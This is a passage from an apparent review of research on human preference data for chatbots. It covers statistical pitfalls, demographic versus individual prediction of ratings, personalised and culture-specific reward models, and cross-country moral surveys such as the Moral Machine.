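Suppose an analyst used these data to test whether each of the 28 models had a different result in each of the 22 groups than it had overall. That makes 616 tests. At the usual 5% level, when there is no real difference, the chance of a false positive is one in twenty per test. The analyst would therefore expect about 31 false positives if no group differed from the rest on any model. Testing all five questions that participants answered would raise the number of tests to 3,080 and the expected false positives to 154.

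The tests overlap because one person's choice can count towards three groups. This makes the number of false alarms less predictable but leaves the average at 31.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It produces few false alarms but misses many real differences. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in about 160 per group. At that sample size, a model's share of wins in one group would have to differ from its overall share by roughly 8 percentage points to be significant on an ordinary test, and by 16 on the corrected one. The corrected test would miss a real difference of 10 points about nine times in ten.

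### Partial pooling

Petrova and colleagues fit one model to all the choices instead of running separate tests. The model extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties. It gives each chatbot one score for all raters, then adds adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The fitting procedure uses partial pooling, which estimates each group's adjustment separately but pulls it towards zero unless the data support it. This moves the estimates for small or noisy groups closer to the overall average.

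To see how the pull works, suppose 26 of the 40 raters in a group (65%) prefer the direct reply to the fever question, compared with 50% overall. Suppose also that earlier data on many groups suggest their true percentages typically lie about 5 points from the average. The sampling error in this group's figure is larger than that, since samples of 40 would typically miss a true figure of 50% by about 7.9 points.

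Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives the standard formula for how much weight the group's own figure deserves:

weight = (spread between groups)² / ((spread between groups)² + (sampling error)²)

Here the weight is 25 / (25 + 62.5), or about 0.29, so the estimate moves 29% of the way from 50% to 65%, to 54%. With 400 raters and the same 65%, the weight would rise to 0.8 and the estimate to 62%. If groups typically differed by 10 points instead of 5, the estimate for the 40 raters would be 59%.

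If true percentages cluster within a few points of 50%, a result of 65% from a sample of 40 is probably too high. It is more likely to come from a fairly ordinary group with an unusual sample than from a group whose true percentage is that high. Under these assumptions, there is still about an 84% chance that most of the group prefers the direct reply. A developer might reasonably act on that if a mistake would do little harm, or recruit more people from the group if it would do a lot.

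Partial pooling makes small groups that really are unusual look more like everyone else than they are. If the true figure for this group were 65%, partial pooling would put it at 54% on average. Raj applied the same formula to individual raters and found that it made predictions better for 72% of them and worse for the other 28%. Groups that researchers find hard to recruit are especially prone to this error, and only more data from them can correct it.

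The partial pooling used for the HUMAINE ranks estimates a separate spread for each trait. It shrinks the adjustments for ethnicity and politics more than those for age, because the estimated differences are smaller. This suppresses false alarms, but the contrast between 2.8 places and 1.3 probably exaggerates the underlying difference in tastes.

### New texts and new raters

A difference between group averages may still be of little use for predicting what one member will choose. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans. The ratings came from five tasks, in which people judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers trained four versions of a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating. The first used only the text; the second also used the rater's age, gender,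 race and education; the third used the text and a code number identifying the rater; and the fourth used all of this information.

They divided the data in two ways. In one, the test texts were new but the raters had all appeared in training. Adding demographic traits improved the predictions in all five tasks, but the code number improved them much more, and adding traits to the code number made little difference. The improvement from traits may therefore not mean that the model had learned how different groups see things.

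In the other test, which used new raters, knowing the raters' traits barely improved the model's predictions over using the text alone. If the model had learned, for example, that older women find certain jokes more offensive, the traits should have improved its predictions for older women who were not in its training data.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the conflict by looking at who benefited in the first test. Some raters had a unique combination of traits, such as the only Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education. Such a description works like a name, which the model can link to that rater's habits. The gains were largest for raters with unique descriptions, and there was no consistent gain for those with common ones, such as the 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with college degrees in the intimacy data. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that people with rare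 combinations of traits might also have more distinctive experiences, but that wouldn't explain why the traits stopped helping when the raters were new.

The test with new raters makes it hard for traits to improve predictions, because many of its texts had appeared in training with other people's ratings. The text-only model could therefore already estimate the average response well, and traits could help only by predicting how raters differed from it. This is still the right comparison for a developer who has an average and wants to know whether demographic data would improve on it.

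Orlikowski and colleagues had already found in 2023 that traits did not improve predictions when the rater's identity was included. They related this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group. Evidence from other studies is mixed. They cite work by Fleisig and colleagues, also from 2023, in which traits improved predictions, but rater codes made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

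### Why 1% of the variance can matter

Wang and colleagues examined the conflict in October 2026, using DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. They measured how much of the disagreement about each item a single trait could explain. The most any trait explained was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Two people from the same group also agreed barely more often than two people from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

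Percentages of variance, like these figures, make group differences look small. If two groups are equal in size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other find a post offensive, group membership explains 1% of the variance in their answers. Coding each answer as 1 (offensive) or 0 (not offensive) gives an overall average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is 1% of 0.25.

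The gap shrinks in the same way when measured by agreement rates. Two people from the same group agree 50.5% of the time, and two people from different groups agree 49.5% of the time. The difference between these agreement rates is the square of the gap between the groups, so a 10-point gap between groups becomes a 1-point difference in agreement. By the same arithmetic, two equal-sized groups that accounted for 6.2% of the variance would have rates of about 62% and 38%.

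In the 55/45 case, knowing someone's group raises the share of correct guesses about that person from 50% to 55%. A study of individual predictions could easily miss this gain, especially if the model had learned the group difference imperfectly. But a survey of 1,000 people from each group would readily detect the 10-point gap. Because the two groups' majorities are on opposite sides, a similar split over two replies could be a critical difference.

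So the poor results for unseen raters show that a demographic label is a weak guide to a person's views, because most disagreement is between members of the same group. Average views may still differ between groups. Some of the variation within groups is noise from people answering the same question inconsistently. If such noise made up half of the total variation, a trait that explained 6.2% of the total would explain 12.4% of the lasting differences between people. Making this correction requires asking raters the same questions more than once.

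Wang and colleagues also report that demographic information improves predictions about groups and populations more than predictions about individuals. They asked nine language models whether a rater would find a text offensive, with or without a description of that rater. Their measure of accuracy for individuals was 58.7% without the description and 58.8% with a prompt that asked the model to reason about the description. When they averaged the predictions for all of a text's raters and compared the result with the true percentage who found it offensive, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128. For single demographic groups, it fell from 0.263 to 0.235.

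They argue that averaging removes the noise that hides a small but systematic effect. When researchers average the ratings of n people, the random part of the error shrinks to 1/n of its size, while a real group difference stays the same. This is correct but probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

A model given only the text has no basis for giving different answers for different raters. If 40% of people find a post offensive, such a model will predict either 0% or 100%. A model also given descriptions of the raters can answer yes for some and no for others, which would usually bring its average closer to 40% even if it assigned those answers at random.

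Results for BERT, an older language model that Wang and colleagues included for comparison, support this explanation. When they averaged BERT's yes-or-no answers over each item's raters, adding descriptions cut the squared error from 0.120 to 0.088. When they used its probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1, the error was 0.029 without descriptions and 0.030 with them. Shuffling the descriptions between raters would test the explanation directly, since any improvement that remained could not come from knowledge of the groups.

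There is better evidence that the models had learned something about the groups. When Wang and colleagues prompted them to reason about how a rater's background might matter, their answers partly matched which groups tended to find posts more offensive than average. The models were much worse at predicting on which posts a group would depart from its usual tendency, beating chance by less than 4 percentage points.

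### Crowdworkers and experts

Groups of raters can also differ in training. MultiPref is unusual because two crowdworkers and two experts judge every pair, so researchers can test whether the kind of rater they hire matters. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a verdict, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

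Two samples of raters from a single pool would also disagree sometimes. Suppose 80% of all people, expert or not, prefer reply A to reply B. Two raters will both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. If we hire two pairs and keep only the cases where each pair is unanimous, the pairs will choose opposite replies in 11% of those cases. Jha's 9.2% could therefore arise without any difference between experts and crowdworkers.

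Researchers could check this with MultiPref's data by repeating the calculation with one crowdworker and one expert on each side. If these mixed teams also reversed each other on about 9% of pairs, expertise would not explain the reversals. The two experts who rated each pair disagreed with each other half the time, so the experts didn't share a single standard.

Jha found that both pools ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref in the same order, because many of the differences on single pairs cancelled out. The pools might rank a longer list differently. Switching pools changed a chatbot's share of wins by up to 2.8 points, and Jha estimates that this would change at least one position in a ranking of ten chatbots 86% of the time, compared with 28% for six. Training a reward model on the verdicts is riskier, because the model learns from individual pairs and not only from the final ranking.

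### Generous and severe raters

When people score replies instead of choosing between them, they can give different scores and still prefer the same reply. Suppose one person scores two replies at 40 and 50, and another scores them at 80 and 90. Their average scores differ by 40 points, but both people prefer the second reply by 10 points.

Raj measured such habits in PRISM. He first trained a reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 raters to convert the model's score for a reply into that person's slider score. The line's offset is higher for generous raters, and its slope is steeper for people who use more of the scale. Because most people rated too few replies to estimate their line precisely, he used partial pooling to pull each line towards the average.

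This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points with a single line for everyone to 23.3. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which were typically about 11 points above or below the average.

The model's accuracy at predicting which reply a person would prefer stayed at 68.3% after the adjustment, because shifting or stretching a person's scale does not change the order of the replies on it. Differences in scale use can therefore make people's scores look far apart even when they prefer the same replies. These differences can still distort a reward model trained on raw scores, since a reply may score well only because a generous person rated it.

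Demographic traits were again poor predictors of how an individual rates. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political views or fluency in English predicted a rater's offset or slope. After a Bonferroni correction, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offset.

PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so some of the people who seem severe may have asked harder questions. PluriHarms avoids this problem because all of its raters scored the same requests. Raj's method reduced the error there by a similar amount, 9.7%, so people's scores differ in level or range even when they judge identical items. But a person who gives high harm scores throughout may be using the slider differently or may think that more requests are harmful, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Asking each rater which requests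 an AI system should refuse would help, because two people who would refuse the same requests but give them different scores differ only in how they use the scale.

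## Prediction experiments: adapting a model to a new person or group

A few of a person's own choices may predict how they will rate a chatbot's replies better than their age, gender and education, which predict little. Several research groups have built preference models that learn from many raters and then adjust to a new person after a handful of choices.

### Shared features and personal weights

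Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. They start with choices and rater codes from many people. A neural network turns each reply into a short list of numbers, called features. At the same time, the training procedure estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature. A reply's score for one person is then

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

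and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices from the scores as usual. Nobody specifies the features in advance. One might track brevity, and another might track something that has no name.

The researchers then freeze the network. They ask a new person to choose one reply from each of a few pairs, and use her choices to estimate only her weights. With the features fixed, this estimation is logistic regression, a standard method that needs little data or computing power.

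The rater codes are essential. Barreto and colleagues also refitted only the last layer of an ordinary pooled model to each new person, and this did no better than the unchanged model, probably because pooling removes the features on which people's preferences differ. If half the raters like short replies and half dislike them, brevity doesn't help to predict the pooled choices, so the network never learns to measure it.

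Freezing the features also limits whose preferences the model can describe. Suppose the features measure only brevity and warmth, and a new group cares about whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor. If two replies are equally short and equally warm, the model will predict an even split between them, no matter how many of the group's choices it is trained on.

### What four choices reveal

Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and the training raters' weights on each average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A positive weight means a person likes short or warm replies. A new user makes four choices. In two, the replies differ by one step in brevity, and she picks the shorter one both times. In the other two, the replies differ by one step in warmth, and she picks the warmer one once.

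Logistic regression fitted to these four choices alone gives no finite weight for brevity, because a larger weight always fits better. A weight of 2 gives her two choices of the shorter option a combined probability of 78%, and a weight of 4 gives 96%. The usual remedy is partial pooling, which here moves the estimate towards the average of the earlier raters.

| | Before any choices | After four choices | 95% range after four choices |
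|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on brevity | 0 | 1.7 | −0.8 to 4.7 |
| Weight on warmth | 0 | 0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

There is still a 10% chance that she prefers long replies. Between a short, cool reply and a long, warm one, the model can predict her preference with only about 80% confidence. It has learned little about her taste for warmth except that it is probably not extreme. If she went on choosing as if her weights were 1.7 and 0, it would take about 30 choices, half on each feature, to bring the margins of error down to roughly 1.3 and 1.0.

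A chatbot that used only the estimates of 1.7 and 0 would ignore this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers a probability distribution over each new person's weights.

### More raters or more answers

Developers with a fixed budget have to decide whether to recruit more raters or ask each one more questions. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average error on its training data can be from its average error across the population. With errors on a scale from 0 to 1, m raters and n answers from each, the gap is at most

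(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

Here W is how much the model's error varies from question to question for the same person, and B is how much its average error varies from person to person. The number g depends on the confidence level we want and is about 3.7 for 95%.

More answers from each rater reduce only the part that contains W. Suppose W is 0.09 and B is 0.01. With 100 raters who give 100 answers each, the bound is 0.043. Unlimited answers from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042. With 10,000 raters who give one answer each, the total number of answers is the same as in the first case, but the bound is 0.009.

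This bound implies that one answer per rater is the best use of a budget for judging a given model, but it does not cover learning the features. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that one choice between two replies from each person generally cannot reveal how tastes are spread across a population. A sensible dataset would therefore have many raters and several answers from each.

### Accuracy on people the model has never seen

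To test their model, Barreto and colleagues simulated 500 users who were not in the training data. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model did not have these properties as inputs and had to learn its own features. After ten choices from a new user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time, better than the pooled model. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, received the same ten choices in their prompts and did no better than chance.

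These users were easier to learn from than people are, because they never contradicted themselves and their tastes were weighted sums, the form the model assumes. In a second test, the researchers used existing reward models in place of people. They trained on the choices of all but one, then predicted the choices of the one left out. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, though the researchers had first removed examples on which two or fewer of these reward models disagreed with the majority.

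*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a blend of a few prototypes. If one prototype likes brisk replies and another likes gentle ones, a newcomer might be 70% the first and 30% the second. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 100%, so the model cannot describe anyone whose tastes are more extreme than the prototypes'.

The main test of PAL used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The results show why researchers should measure gains on people whose choices they left out of training. A rival method that learns each rater's preferences predicted 91.0% of the choices of raters it had trained on, but only 55.3% of the choices of new raters, about the same as the pooled model's 55.4%. Given ten choices from each new rater, PAL predicted 91.6%.

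That figure comes from a version of the dataset in which Chen and colleagues based the labels on summary length. The majority of raters always preferred the longer summary and the minority always preferred the shorter one. PAL had two prototypes, matching the number of rater types, and a single choice between a long summary and a short one would almost identify a newcomer's type. The result therefore doesn't show that PAL can learn a stranger's real tastes from ten choices.

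*LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, is nearly the same as the reward-feature model. It learns a small set of shared scoring functions and gives each person a weight on each, as Freedman explains in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). In the original version the weights cannot be negative, so if one person likes exactly what another dislikes, the model needs a separate function for each. Freedman allows negative weights. She also reports that Shenfeld and colleagues needed only ten comparisons to fit a new person with PReF, a closely related method they developed. The number of shared dimensions is usually small. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used two prototypes for PAL, eight functions for LoRe and sixteen features for PReF.

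Freedman proposes keeping the shared functions fixed for years and fitting new weights as a society's values change. Her demonstration uses simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries who give different weights to the same six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. It therefore doesn't test what happens when a later generation cares about something the earlier raters never considered.

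Clustering rests on a stronger assumption, that a population consists of a few types and that everyone within a type wants the same things. If this is true, a few choices are enough to place a newcomer. For example, if one of two types picks a certain kind of reply 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time, the majority of five choices identifies a newcomer's type correctly 94% of the time. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 of the real Reddit TL;DR raters into two clusters. A pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the models for the two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%, all close to chance. The same 21 people supplied the training and test data, so the experiment didn't test predictions for new people.

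### Learning from examples in the prompt

Another approach skips the fitting step and includes a few of a person's choices in the input to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer then predicts the person's next choice. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple transformer will always mispredict some new people, even with unlimited examples.

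The network averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by a fixed set of numbers to estimate their weights. This underestimates strong preferences because the S-shaped choice curve flattens as preferences get stronger. When two replies are one step apart in brevity, people with weights of 1, 2 and 4 on brevity choose the shorter one 73%, 88% and 98% of the time, so it leads by 46, 76 and 96 percentage points. A multiplier that turns 46 into the correct weight of 1 turns 96 into 2.1 instead of 4.

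Sun and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no choices alone are fundamentally insufficient, but their proof covers only this kind of network. Logistic regression accounts for the curve and can recover the weights from enough varied choices.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence drifts towards one option until it reaches a threshold. Under this model, dividing a person's average choice, coded as +1 or −1, by the average time taken gives a number proportional to the gap between the two scores, so a fixed multiplier can convert that number into the gap.

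They tested this on 42 people's real choices between pairs of foods. For people outside the training data, accuracy after 16 example choices was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. After four choices, it was 58.1% without them and 60.5% with them. Response times may be harder to use when people rate chatbot replies, because a long reply or a phone call can slow a rater down. But slowness can also be a sign that the choice was close, as it seemed to be in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study.

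| Method | How it assumes people vary | Choices from each new person | Accuracy on new people | Pooled model on new people | Who made the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | Personal weights on shared features | 10 | About 70% | Lower | 500 simulated users |
| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | Blends of a few prototypes | 10 | 91.6% | 55.4% | Raters with labels based on length |
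| Clustering (Shashidhar and colleagues) | A few types, alike within each type | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 21 real raters |
| In-context adaptation (Sun and colleagues) | Personal weights, inferred from examples | 16 | 63.1%, or 70.5% with response times | Not given | 42 people choosing food |

The percentages in the table are not comparable because they come from different tasks, some much easier than others. The highest percentage comes from the most artificial data.

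Real data on chatbots and summaries make thorough tests difficult. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats half the people in each dataset as new, which is the right design. After filtering, PRISM has 1,287 people but only about six conversations from each, too few to measure individual tastes well. Reddit TL;DR has about 3,750 choices per person but only 40 people, 20 of them new, which is too few to represent a population.

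### Eight methods compared

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests eight methods on the same three datasets. The labels in P-SOUPS come from artificial users designed to have opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models in place of human users. The Reddit TL;DR dataset contains real choices by its five most active raters.

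When users disagreed strongly, the accuracy of the best and worst methods differed by up to 36%. The best method also learned from other users, but it improved on a separate reward model for each user by at most 6%. On the Reddit data, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. These results are for users whose choices were in the training data, so the 36% difference doesn't measure how the methods perform on new people.

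Dong and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to what they call room for personalisation, the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistently people answer. In the Reddit data, the majority verdict matched each of the five raters' choices 81% to 87% of the time. If each rater made their own usual choice 90% of the time, a perfect personal model could gain only 3 to 9 percentage points. In Personal-LLM, the majority verdict matched one user 93% of the time and another only 33%, so a personal model could help the second user a lot.

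*P-GenRM* (2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tuned reward model predicts about 63% of choices in a version of PRISM prepared for personalisation research, and that using a model with nearly nine times as many parameters makes almost no difference. PRISM has no planned repeats, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 37% is personal taste, which a personalised model could learn, and how much is noise.

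Dong and colleagues also tested adaptation to new users in Personal-LLM, with 30, 100 or 300 choices from each. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network to generalise from a few examples, came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on 100,000 choices. Using the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model, perhaps because there were so few existing users. All of these users were simulated and perfectly consistent.

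Personalisation can also lower a reward model's scores on tests of safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that already did well on these tests and fine-tuned it to individual users, and its scores fell by up to 20%. The large drops came from training on the two synthetic datasets, while training on the Reddit data changed the scores little. The drop is measured against the model before any fine-tuning, so part of it may come from training on a narrow set of choices rather than from fitting one person. A comparison with the same model fine-tuned on everybody's choices for the same length of time would separate the two effects. Either way, a developer who personalises a reward model needs to test its safety again afterwards.

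### A benchmark for individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading reward models judge what a particular user wants. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different user, and a list of the points each user wanted the answer to cover. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

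Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 75.9%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 75.5% on society and culture, and 72.4% on art and entertainment. PAL scored between 49% and 51%, far below its 91.6% on the length-based labels, although it had little to learn from, with only one question per user.

In the main test, the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so the 75.9% doesn't measure how well they understand individuals. They did better than chance because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, what one user wants partly overlaps with what most people want. The preferred answers were also somewhat better in general. Human checkers rated them between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a further advantage because it wrote both answers.

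When Ma and colleagues added a user's earlier questions to the reward models' input, accuracy fell. When they first trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. So the earlier questions contained useful information that the reward models could not extract on their own. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

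The labels come from the lists, not from users choosing between the two answers, so the benchmark measures whether a model can recognise an answer that meets a user's stated requirements. A user might still prefer the other answer after seeing both.

### Models for countries and cultures

A developer may know only a user's country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to build reward models for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The researchers split each country's participants into training and test groups, so all the test choices came from new people.

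| Training | Average accuracy, older reward model | Average accuracy, newer reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None for the country | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's training choices | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best version of the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The new method uses the general model to decide which choices to learn from. It discards pairs on which the country's raters and the general model mostly agree. The more strongly the two disagree on a remaining pair, the less weight that pair gets. In the simplest version, a choice counts for 37% of its normal weight if the general model scores the rejected reply one point higher, and 5% if the gap is three points. The selected data was useful, beating a random selection of the same size by about 3.5 points.

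The gain from country data almost disappears with the newer model, which did about as well without country data as the older one did after training on it. Oh and colleagues may therefore have mostly taught the older model what people everywhere like in a chatbot. One could check this by training a model on Chilean raters and testing it on Mexican ones. If it did as well as a model trained on Mexican raters, the improvement would not be specific to Mexico.

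The results also show that treating every disagreement as cultural can reduce accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained the older model only on the choices it got wrong, without the weighting, its accuracy on new people from the same country fell to 46.9%, worse than chance. The general model was wrong about 41% of the time in these countries, and many of those errors must have involved individual taste or careless answers.

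The samples are also small. A country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to qualify, and 15% of them went into the test group, so the smallest test groups would have had about three people. All the conversations were in English, which many Chileans, Mexicans and Israelis do not normally speak at home.

Larger cultural datasets mostly rely on synthetic replies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 8,576 questions covering ten cultures. The models had to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%, and questions about values were the hardest. Language models wrote the good answers using a reference text about the right culture and the bad ones using a mismatched text. Three people checked 200 sets of answers for each culture and agreed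 with the labels more than 80% of the time. The test therefore measures how well a model picks answers that match what reference works and surveys report about a culture. Even this ability may be shallow, because the scores most models gave depended more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the substance of the answer.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from a values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preferences for 25 countries. Training on them brought a language model's answers up to 27.7% closer to the target countries' survey results. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the adapted model's replies to be more representative of their national values. This doesn't show that they would rather receive those replies, since a Brazilian might recognise a reply as typically Brazilian and still prefer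 the other one.

### When datasets conflict

Developers often combine preference datasets from several sources, and people in one dataset can seem to want the opposite of what people in another want. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to name the features on which datasets conflict.

Their method converts both replies in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses the difference using 32 features learned for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. In predicting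 preferences, the features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its replies differ, from the preferences its raters express. To compare raters across datasets, they used a language model to check for the same features in 10,000 pairs of replies from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to win on Reddit and LM Arena, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters in HH-RLHF preferred replies that avoided violent or illegal requests, while on LM Arena a refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

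LM Arena may attract people with different values, but the same people could also produce such a conflict if the questions differed. Suppose everybody prefers a joke 60% of the time when the question is light and 20% of the time when it is serious. Jokes would then win 52% of the time in a dataset where 80% of the questions are light, but only 28% of the time in one where 80% are serious.

Movva and colleagues found a likely case of this in Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters discuss subjects connected with their values. Replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. The raters probably didn't dislike environmentalism itself, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Someone who wants a cheap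 hotel may reject a reply about eco-lodges and still care about the climate. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to score replies about sustainability lower even when a user asks about it.

Having Reddit users and HH-RLHF raters judge the same replies to the same questions would show whether a conflict between the two sources comes from differences between the raters. If both groups made the same choices, the conflict would be due to the questions, the replies or the setting.

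Rater codes allow a more direct comparison within one dataset. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary from rater to rater in Community Alignment and estimated how much it varied. Raters differed most, by far, on the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If that preference is stable and does not just reflect the questions those raters ask, it is a critical difference.

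They then tested whether learning this one preference would improve predictions. They fitted a general model to the raters who had contributed least, then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs for each of the more active raters, who were new to the model. They based each adjustment on up to 16 of the rater's conversations, with partial pooling towards the general weight, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy, measured as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, rose by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. Developers can also choose which features to adjust, so a chatbot could learn that someone likes paragraphs without learning to repeat that person's politics back to them.

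## Surveys across countries: sampling, wording and the options offered

Before adapting a chatbot to a country, a developer needs to know whether people there want different things from it than people elsewhere do. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions. Answers from two countries may differ because their people want different things, but they may also differ because of who answered, how they understood the question or which options they could choose.

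### The Moral Machine

One of the largest of these surveys was about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by website visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would kill some characters and spare others.

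The characters could be humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of these six features and one that was entirely random. In every dilemma, the site also randomized which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

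This randomisation let the researchers use conjoint analysis, which estimates the effect of each feature separately. For age, they compared how often young and old characters survived, averaging over everything else. Young characters were jaywalking about as often as old ones, so the effect of jaywalking cancelled out. The difference in the probability of survival was 0.49, which means that visitors saved the younger group about 75% of the time when a dilemma set it against an older one and only one could live. Visitors also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Their preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker.

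As with the fever question, 75% could mean that each visitor saves the young three times in four, or that three quarters of visitors always do. It is hard to tell which from the data, because the site drew its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

About 493,000 visitors also gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religious views. None of these traits changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and none divided visitors into two groups with opposite preferences. For example, women favoured saving female characters more than men did, but men favoured it too, so a car that followed the majority in either group would make the same choice.

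Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the nine effects on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations each country was from the average. A clustering program grouped countries with similar profiles into three large clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, showed a weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, showed a stronger preference for the young and also favoured women and fit people more than the other clusters.

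The common scale can make countries look further apart than they are. Suppose the age effect averages 0.50 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A country with an effect of 0.40 would be two standard deviations below average and would stand out on a chart, although its visitors still save the younger group 70% of the time. Small samples also add noise. If 101 people each complete one session, they judge about 200 dilemmas about age, and the margin of error on their country's age effect is about 0.12.

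### Who visited the site

The visitors were volunteers who found a viral website. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may not represent their countries' populations, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive.

Self-selection can create a gap between two countries' survey results even if their populations are identical. Suppose that in both countries, a quarter of people follow technology news, and 80% of them would save the younger group, compared with 60% of everyone else. The true figure in each country is 65%. If the survey site spreads through technology blogs in one country and through newspapers and schools in the other, the results will be about 80% and 65%. More visitors from the same sources would not remove this 15-point gap.

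Awad and colleagues defend their data by pointing out that people in countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Random errors would not produce this pattern, but self-selection could contribute to it if the kind of person who visits such a site also depends on a country's wealth and culture. For example, visitors from richer countries with stronger institutions were less willing to save jaywalkers. The researchers suggest this is because people in poorer countries see more rules broken without punishment. The difference could also arise because fewer people in poorer countries were online, making their visitors a more unusual group.

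### Adding the option of equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not tell a self-driving car to ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how such cars should be programmed, with separate questions for each feature. They randomly assigned about half to choose between two options, such as saving men or saving women. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

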